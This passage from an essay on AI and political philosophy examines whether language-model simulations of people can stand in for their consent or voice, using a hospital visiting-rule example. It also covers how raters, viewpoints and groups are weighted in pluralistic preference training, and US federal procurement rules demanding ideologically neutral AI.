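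So the manager has to answer for the rule. He is the patients' representative, if they have one, and the portrait is part of his evidence. This makes the dispute less serious, since few people object to a representative who reads surveys. But if a patient complains about the rule and he replies that the model showed she would accept it, he hasn't given her a reason for the rule, and he is treating her complaint as a mistake about what she would accept.

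Some developers have tried to build authorisation and accountability into the software. On the platform described in *Habermolt*, an AI agent interviews its user and then joins online deliberations in her name. She can edit what it wrote, ask for a new version, or withdraw it, and a weekly email shows her one of the agent's recent actions. In Pitkin's terms, this is a big improvement on simulating members of the public without their knowledge. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had revised one.

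There is some reason to doubt that the other 83 were satisfied. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. A correction also changes only what the agent writes in future. To fix its earlier contributions, the user has to find each one herself, so the more the agent has written, the more she has to check.

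### Claims need someone to make them

An example in Stephen Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) helps to explain what is missing from the printout. Someone has stepped on your foot, and you want to give him a reason to move. You could show him that you are in pain without speaking, just by whimpering. If he sympathises, he will want the pain to stop, and anyone else who could stop it would have the same reason to do so.

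Or you could demand that he get off. He can accept the demand as valid only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it, and then you have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason. It depends on a relation in which one person can address a claim to another and hold him answerable for his response.

Darwall also imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet, and even treats this as the most important rule there is, but denies that he answers to anyone for following it. In Darwall's view, this man respects the rule without respecting the people. A manager with a perfect portrait could end up in the same position. Like the whimper, the portrait shows him that patients are suffering and gives him a good reason to act, and many managers have less to go on. But he could act on it for years without thinking that he owed any patient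 an answer.

The difference matters when someone has a right that she could waive. Suppose the hospital has promised a patient a single room, and the model predicts that she would give it up for someone who is dying. The manager has her moved while she is asleep. In the morning, she tells him that of course she would have agreed if he had asked. The prediction was correct, but she still has a complaint, because only she could release the hospital from its promise.

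Some philosophers doubt that all of morality works as Darwall thinks. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that he faces a dilemma, since he holds both that addressing someone gives that person a reason they wouldn't otherwise have and that every moral obligation is second-personal in this way. This might be a problem because the man standing on your foot seems obliged to move before you say anything. Darwall can reply that the demand needn't come from you, as anyone may make it on behalf of the moral community. That reply is useful on a ward, where a nurse often has to make a claim for a patient who can't. The complaint about the single room requires only that some rights belong to a person in such a way that nobody else can waive them for her, so it doesn't depend on settling this question.

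A portrait of a group also records how often people give a reason, not how good it is. Suppose 30 patients object to overnight visitors. Twenty-nine mention noise, and one says the visitors' folding beds block the fire door. If she is right, her reason is enough to rule out overnight visits until somebody moves the beds, and it would be no better if the other 29 had repeated it. But a model trained to match the patients' comments would mention the fire door about 3% of the time.

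Twenty-nine complaints are good evidence that the ward is noisy, and 29 sleepless patients seem to matter more than one, though anyone who takes the separateness of persons seriously will be careful about adding up their losses. But the manager needs to know what the numbers are evidence of. Counting complaints can't settle whether a door is blocked, just as Kant thought that counting votes can't settle whether a poem is beautiful. Somebody has to go and look, and the patient who reported the door can show them which one she means.

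### Consent to being simulated

Similar questions arise about replacing human research participants with language models. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed doing so. Fourteen mentioned speed and eight mentioned cost. Ten were broadly in favour, five were mixed, and only one was critical.

Some of Agnew and colleagues' objections are technical, and better models might remove them, but others would apply even to a perfect simulation. Participants can withhold their data, drop out, say they are unhappy with a study, or report it to a regulator or a journalist. When a model takes their place, they lose these powers, and the developer gains most of them. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that people might not want to take part, but think a developer who believes this should ask them.

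A more accurate simulation can be worse for the person it portrays. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of an employer who simulates whether an employee will resign or help to form a union. An accurate simulation would let the employer act against her before she had said anything, though an inaccurate one might get the wrong person into trouble. Her interest in how accurate the simulation is therefore differs from the employer's.

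The same paper describes a hypothetical clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient called Diego before treating Diego himself. It acknowledges that this could spare him harm where trial and error is dangerous. But it warns that Diego could become "an object of prediction rather than a participant in interpretation", and that staff could mistake the model's acceptance of a treatment plan for his own. It uses the term "shadow twins" for simulations built from people's data without their meaningful consent.

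Consenting to be modelled is different from consenting to whatever someone later decides with the model's help. A patient who lets the hospital use her interview to predict her views on visitors hasn't agreed to any visiting rule, or to the hospital using the interview next year to predict whether she would make a fuss about going home early. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which is about digital recreations of Holocaust survivors, asks what people would need to know to consent to a duplicate of themselves, and whether they could later withdraw that consent.

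Much current work doesn't address these questions. *Clones in the Machine* (Brooke, 2025) objects that digital replicas of users persist in research data without the users' consent. *OdysSim* (2026), which trained a model to simulate human behaviour, used public datasets and relied on the consent that participants had given to the original studies. The datasets' licences allowed this, but someone who once joined a study of chatbots may never have imagined helping to build a general simulator of people.

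Consent from the person portrayed may not be enough either, because people's records also contain information about others. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that an archive of someone's private conversations can include a relative's address or a friend's sexual history. A two-hour interview with a patient could easily cover her husband's drinking.

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that researchers can't avoid the problem by simulating fictional people. To prove that a simulation is realistic, they have to compare it with the behaviour of real individuals, and by then they have built something close to a replica of those individuals. The study used politicians' public posts and ordinary users' replies to them without anyone's explicit consent. Its argument is a good reason to doubt that made-up names solve the problem. It doesn't show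 that realism and consent are incompatible, since Park and colleagues recruited more than a thousand people who agreed to long interviews. Recruiting and interviewing people costs more than collecting posts, which probably explains much of the difference in how the two studies handled consent.

### The case for acting on the portrait

The strongest reply to all this is that officials already act on statistics, and they should. A hospital uses records of past emergencies to decide how many surgeons to have on call, and patients who need emergency surgery don't complain that they weren't consulted. Consulting everyone affected by every decision would take too much of managers' and patients' time, and some patients would have to relive things they would rather forget. Agnew and colleagues, who found that six of the proposals they reviewed mention protecting participants, concede that the technical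 shortcomings of current models don't weaken this argument.

Critics often compare a statistical portrait with a conversation, but the real alternative may be a guess. The visiting rule will apply to next month's patients, but the manager can't interview them because most don't yet know they will be ill. He can ignore them, imagine them, or model them from the records of similar people. Modelling them seems the most respectful option if the model is any good.

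Political theorists also accept some representation without formal authorisation. Mansbridge describes legislators who speak for people outside their own districts, who can't vote for them. Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that people may sometimes informally represent a group they don't belong to, such as when speaking up would be too great a burden for its members or expose them to serious harm. For example, a patient who is in the country illegally might be glad if somebody else told the manager why her family only dares to visit at night. Salkin has human representatives in mind, who can at least feel embarrassed when they get it wrong, so her argument better supports a nurse who uses a model to speak for such patients than a model on its own.

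Another possibility is to model people who already have authority to speak for others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reconstructs viewpoints from the public records of elected representatives, so it needs no data from citizens. Politicians have little reason to object to someone studying how they voted. But voters elected the politicians, not the reconstructions, so the reconstructions can't replace them as representatives.

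The argument is strongest for stakeholders who can't speak. The manager can't ask a sedated patient for her view, so he can choose only between better and worse portraits of her. One that draws on what she said last week may well be better than a tired doctor's impression. Her relatives can still challenge the portrait, and so can she when she wakes up.

People's own reports can also be wrong. One researcher in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* had interviewed occupational therapists who work with Alzheimer's patients. In the first interview, the therapists said they tried not to separate people with dementia from everyone else. By the fourth day, they admitted that they often had to. Good statistics could have given a more accurate picture than the first interview alone. But further conversation corrected that picture, so the case also supports the argument for listening more.

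Since the eighteenth century, people have argued about whether a representative should do what her constituents say or what she judges to be good for them. Theorists call the first kind of representative a delegate and the second a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this distinction to AI systems that represent people, and cites Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol as a famous defence of the trustee.

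A patient might say that she sleeps well with her husband in the room, while the monitor beside her bed records that she wakes nine times a night. A trustee would be right to take the record seriously, but if he showed it to her, she might say that she would rather wake nine times next to her husband than sleep through the night alone. The record can show that she is wrong about how often she wakes, but not which of these she should prefer. Burke had to face his electors again, whereas a trustee who never shows the patient the record avoids having to answer to her.

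### What each side would accept

Critics mostly agree with proponents that simulations can be used to prepare for contact with people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to try out experiments before human participants take part. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) helps designers examine their assumptions about neurodivergent users of an interface, and describes this as model inspection, "not surrogate participation". Some critics are wary even of these uses. One of the researchers who questioned GPT-4 thought that a simulated pilot could commit a project to a direction that real participants would never have suggested.

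Defenders of simulation also accept limits on its use. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) says synthetic respondents may suit testing question wording, comparing broad groups and suggesting hypotheses, but sets much stricter standards for using them in place of individuals. Few people would let a prediction replace a signature on a surgical consent form or a vote in an election. That leaves decisions like the visiting rule, where the manager could ask the people concerned but would find it slow and tiresome.

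An experiment could test the practical side of the disagreement. The manager and his counterparts at other hospitals would each write down the rule they would choose from the portrait alone, then meet their patients and see whether they changed their minds. If managers often changed their rules even where the model had predicted every answer correctly, defenders should accept that portraits leave out something that decisions need. If managers almost never did, critics would lose their best practical argument for the meetings.

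That result wouldn't satisfy a critic who sides with the patient in the single room, because her complaint didn't depend on the model being wrong. Evidence that patients had authorised the model might. They would have to know what the model is for, choose it over being asked, see what it attributes to them, and be able to withdraw without losing anything. Habermolt's figures can't show whether people would be content with this, since a user who never corrects her agent may approve of what it wrote or may not have read it. Its developers could pay a random sample of users to read everything their agents had written and mark what they would take back. If those users took back very little and still wanted an agent, it would be hard to insist that they ought to attend the meetings themselves.

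## Which views count, and how much

Suppose every patient on a hospital ward had an agent that she had chosen and checked. The hospital would still have to decide whether relatives get agents too, and whether a relative's agent counts as much as a patient's. Ordinary preference training settles such questions by accident, because a person who makes more comparisons has more influence on the reward model. To settle them deliberately, a developer needs a list of people or viewpoints and a weight for each.

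### Counting people

Suppose the 100 people who ranked the hospital's visiting rules are 55 patients and 45 relatives. All the relatives and 15 of the patients want A (overnight visitors in every room). The other 40 patients want B (single rooms only), and ten of them have been on the ward for more than a month. A wins 60 to 40 if the manager counts everyone equally, but B wins 40 to 15 if he counts only patients.

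| Rule | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counts once | 60% | 40% |
| Patients and relatives count equally as groups | 64% | 36% |
| Each patient counts double | 48% | 52% |
| Each of the ten long-stay patients counts four times | 46% | 54% |

Counting each person once is the usual democratic rule, and it has the advantage that nobody has to judge how much anyone else matters. But it gives a patient who lies awake every night the same weight as a cousin who might visit once. It also lets a patient with six devoted children bring six extra votes for A.

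Giving each group equal weight stops a large group from outvoting a small one on every question, but it makes a person's influence depend on the size of their group. In this example, a relative counts about a fifth more than a patient. With 95 patients and five relatives, each relative would count as much as 19 patients. Somebody also has to define the groups, and dividing the patients into three groups with the same split of opinion would be enough to make B win.

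The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On the ward, B overtakes A once a patient counts more than 1.8 times as much as a relative. But stakes are hard to measure. A daughter whose father is dying may have more at stake than a man with earplugs who is recovering from a knee operation, and people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes if they know this will give them more influence. The manager could use facts that are harder to inflate, such as nights spent on the ward, but these would not reflect the daughter's stake.

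Giving more weight to expertise is also an old idea. Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, replies to such proposals that being right about something doesn't give a person authority over others. A developer who needs ratings of answers about drug doses should ask pharmacists, because those answers can be factually wrong. But a night nurse's knowledge of how often whispering wakes people gives her no special authority on whether one patient's company matters more than another's sleep. Her knowledge is a better reason to let everyone hear her before they vote than to give her extra votes.

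### Counting viewpoints

A model that presents several views in one answer often gives each about the same space, which in effect weights the viewpoints equally. If the manager lists two viewpoints, one for company and one for quiet, A and B get half the weight each. But the 40 patients who want B have different complaints. Noise keeps 25 of them awake, and the other 15 dislike having strangers around when they are undressed. If the manager lists these complaints as separate viewpoints, each of the three viewpoints gets a third, and B's total rises from 50% to 67%.

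Supporters of A can respond by splitting their viewpoint into comfort, safety and the needs of relatives who work all day. The list then has three entries for A and two for B, which gives A 60% of the weight. With m entries for A and n for B, A's weight is m/(m + n), so whoever edits the list can bring it as close to 0% or 100% as they like without anyone on the ward changing their mind.

Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it prevents this, since 25% and 15% still add up to 40%. But that amounts to one vote per person again, so a view that two people hold gets almost no weight. Protecting small minorities therefore requires a test for whether two viewpoints are really different. One possible test is whether a remedy could satisfy people who hold one view but not people who hold the other. Earplugs would help with noise but not with privacy, so this split seems fair.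 The test only limits an editor's freedom to split groups, because an ingenious editor can probably find some remedy that divides almost any group.

### Views that rest on mistakes or deny others' standing

Suppose ten relatives say they want A because they have heard, wrongly, that B would end daytime visits as well. It would be better for the manager to correct the mistake and ask them again than to discard their votes. If all ten switch to B, the ward is split 50 to 50, but if they still want A, they have some other reason. A model that listed the rumour as one more viewpoint would create false balance, but it should still count the relatives' wish to visit after the rumour is corrected.

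Views that deny other people's standing are harder to deal with, because facts may not change them. Rawls discussed such views in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. He called this reasonable pluralism. A reasonable person, in his sense, is willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them if they do, and accepts that careful reasoning can lead people to different conclusions. Rawls held that political principles must be acceptable to every reasonable person. Someone who wants others to have fewer rights is not reasonable in this sense, so her objections don't count against the principles, though she keeps her own rights.

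Sorensen and colleagues use "reasonable" differently from Rawls. In their definition of Overton pluralism, an answer can be reasonable simply because a significant part of the population agrees with it. If a third of a country wanted to take the vote away from a religious minority, that demand could qualify as reasonable under their definition, but never under Rawls's.

Critics object to how Rawls decides who counts as reasonable. Chantal Mouffe argues that this decision is a political act that Rawls presents as a moral requirement. Leif Wenar points out that the condition about careful reasoning excludes many religious believers who gladly live on fair terms with others but think anyone who looked honestly would share their faith. Estlund adds that any group could declare that only its members' agreement counts, so Rawls needs a further reason for choosing the group he calls reasonable.

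Wenar's objection is a good reason to exclude fewer views than Rawls did. A developer could ignore what people think about one another's reasoning and exclude only demands to treat some people as counting for less. Mouffe would still be right that someone has to decide which demands fit that description. But including every demand is also a decision, and the people whose standing is in dispute would have the most reason to complain about it.

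The manager can also reject a demand without ignoring the person who makes it. If a patient says that foreigners' families shouldn't stay overnight, he can give that demand no weight and still count her need for sleep. Similarly, a developer can exclude views from the weighting and still train the model to explain them accurately, which a historian may need it to do.

### People outside the sample

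A developer also decides how much each view counts by choosing whom to recruit. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, went further than most to find a varied group. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and rated answers from 21 language models in live conversations. To make the British and American samples representative, the researchers needed at least 300 people from each country. These two countries therefore supply roughly two-fifths of the participants, although they have about 5% of the world's population. A developer who pooled the ratings without adjusting them would give a British or American person many times the weight of a person from elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that their participants, all English-speaking adults, were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

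Children use chatbots too, and they will live with the results for longer than adults. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, children have a right to express their views on matters that affect them, and adults should give those views "due weight" according to the child's age and maturity. A ten-year-old whose father is in hospital could tell the ward manager what it is like to leave him when visiting hours end at eight o'clock. But the Convention doesn't set a numerical weight for children's views, and researchers have good reasons to be careful about recruiting children to rate a model's worst answers.

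Nobody can ask future people for their views. If each of them counted as much as a living person, they might outnumber the living so heavily that present opinions would hardly matter. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to speak as if they lived in 2060, and they tended to favour more ambitious long-term plans than other residents did. Young's objection applies fully here, because no one from 2060 can correct what is said on their behalf. It may be wiser to treat future people as Sen treats foreigners in his open impartiality, by considering arguments from their perspective without giving them votes.

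### When the answers on offer are too alike

Recruiting a wider range of people helps only if they can express what they want. PRISM asked participants to rate the importance of different qualities in a model on a scale from 0 to 100. They agreed fairly closely that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89. They differed more on whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so some people cared a lot and others hardly at all.

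Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether such differences could show up in people's choices between answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. Language models generated all four, and for most requests the researchers curated three of them to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

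People in every country disagreed widely. Most were near the middle, but a substantial number fell in each of the four corners, so a single "Indian" or "American" view would describe either country badly. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The exact figure is uncertain because a GPT-4o judge placed the models' answers on the two dimensions, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose position the researchers already knew.

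This uniformity limits what people can express in preference training. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets contained at least one answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Someone who has lost a relative and wants comfort from her faith may have only secular replies to choose from. Training on answers sampled this way did not reliably move models towards any of the four kinds of value, and neither did training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models.

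As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. Models trained on these sets learned all four kinds of preference better. The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons from the same five countries. People explained their choice in 44% of cases, which could help a developer find out whether the choice rested on a mistake.

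### Whose ratings change the model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of raters changes a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to requests about gender, scoring each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different answers. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed at least a little 85% of the time.

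Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. By the researchers' estimates, men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. But agreement within each group was modest, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so giving each group one vote would hide most of the disagreement.

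Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Scores were higher by a similar amount with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores about 3.5 points lower than training on men's. These effects were small but consistent across the models.

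The results show that the choice of raters matters, but not that liberals or white people are better raters. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, it applied a single definition of emotional awareness. If groups define emotional awareness differently, a judge that applies the liberals' definition will give higher scores to the model that liberals trained. A fairer comparison would have each group judge every model.

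The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. Each number is the change in toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety. That is plausible, but averaging the ratings worked almost as well, and an average doesn't record who disagreed. Majority voting may mainly lose information about how strongly people objected. The amount of data may also have contributed, since raters agreed completely on only about 260 answers. Lower toxicity also isn't the same as fairer representation.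 Choosing the raters afterwards, as in jury learning, requires the separate ratings even if an average trains the model just as well.

### Governments that demand neutrality

Governments have begun to set their own conditions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The United States government instead asks for neutrality in the models it buys.

President Trump signed the main order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless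 the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy this last requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. If a model breaks the rules, the vendor may have to pay for its removal.

Supporters have a reasonable case. The order doesn't restrict private sales, and a government doesn't have to pay for tools that it considers slanted. The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was a factual error whatever the motive. There is also some evidence that AI models have a political lean. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but it never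 gave only the right's side. Such counts depend on who decides what is left-leaning, and sometimes the evidence favours one side.

Critics reply that the order isn't neutral. Its definition of DEI includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a model could break the rule by discussing topics that many social scientists treat as empirical. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the administration treats attempts to reduce discrimination as ideological interference. This criticism applies most strongly to the order's wording, since the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

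The guidance told agencies to update their buying policies by March 2026, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Vendors have to supply a usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for results of political bias tests, such as those that use pairs of opposing requests. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to address existing contracts.

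The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. Its drafts of March and June 2026 required vendors to follow the principles. According to 商傳媒, a trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others objected that the standards were vague and that models, which produce probable answers, can't guarantee perfect accuracy. The final clause, which applies to new solicitations from 19 October, drops most of this language. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

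In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change with a "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological".

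The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that its 20 October guidance describes compliance as mandatory and supplies contract templates that officials can adapt. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Lyskawa (2026) reports a concern in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and so deter smaller companies. Two buyers acting under the same order may therefore test a vendor's neutrality differently.

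The order's call for disclosure seems easier to defend than its demand for neutrality. Users can judge a slant they know about, and disclosure doesn't require officials to find the midpoint of every dispute. Any midpoint also depends on which views are counted. An answer about public health insurance halfway between the positions of the two American parties would be well to one side in much of Europe.

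### What a survey can't tell the manager

Evidence could settle more of this than people who argue about neutrality tend to assume. Researchers could train models on the same ratings, weighted differently, while keeping the amount of data equal, and have people from every group judge the results. They could also recruit some of the people earlier samples left out and see whether the model's answers change. Government buyers could publish their paired requests and have supporters of both parties grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

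The hospital manager can work out the result under every rule that anyone seriously proposes. If A won under all of them, nobody would need to argue about weights. In this case, B wins if a patient counts more than 1.8 times as much as a relative, so people can at least see what they disagree about. They can also find out how much sleep a patient loses and whether a relative would visit every night or once a month.

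The manager still can't tell from any of this whether a patient should count twice as much as a relative. He could let the 100 people vote on it, but he would already need weights to count their votes. Whoever has authority over the ward has to choose a rule and defend it to the people who would have won under a different rule, including those who had no vote.
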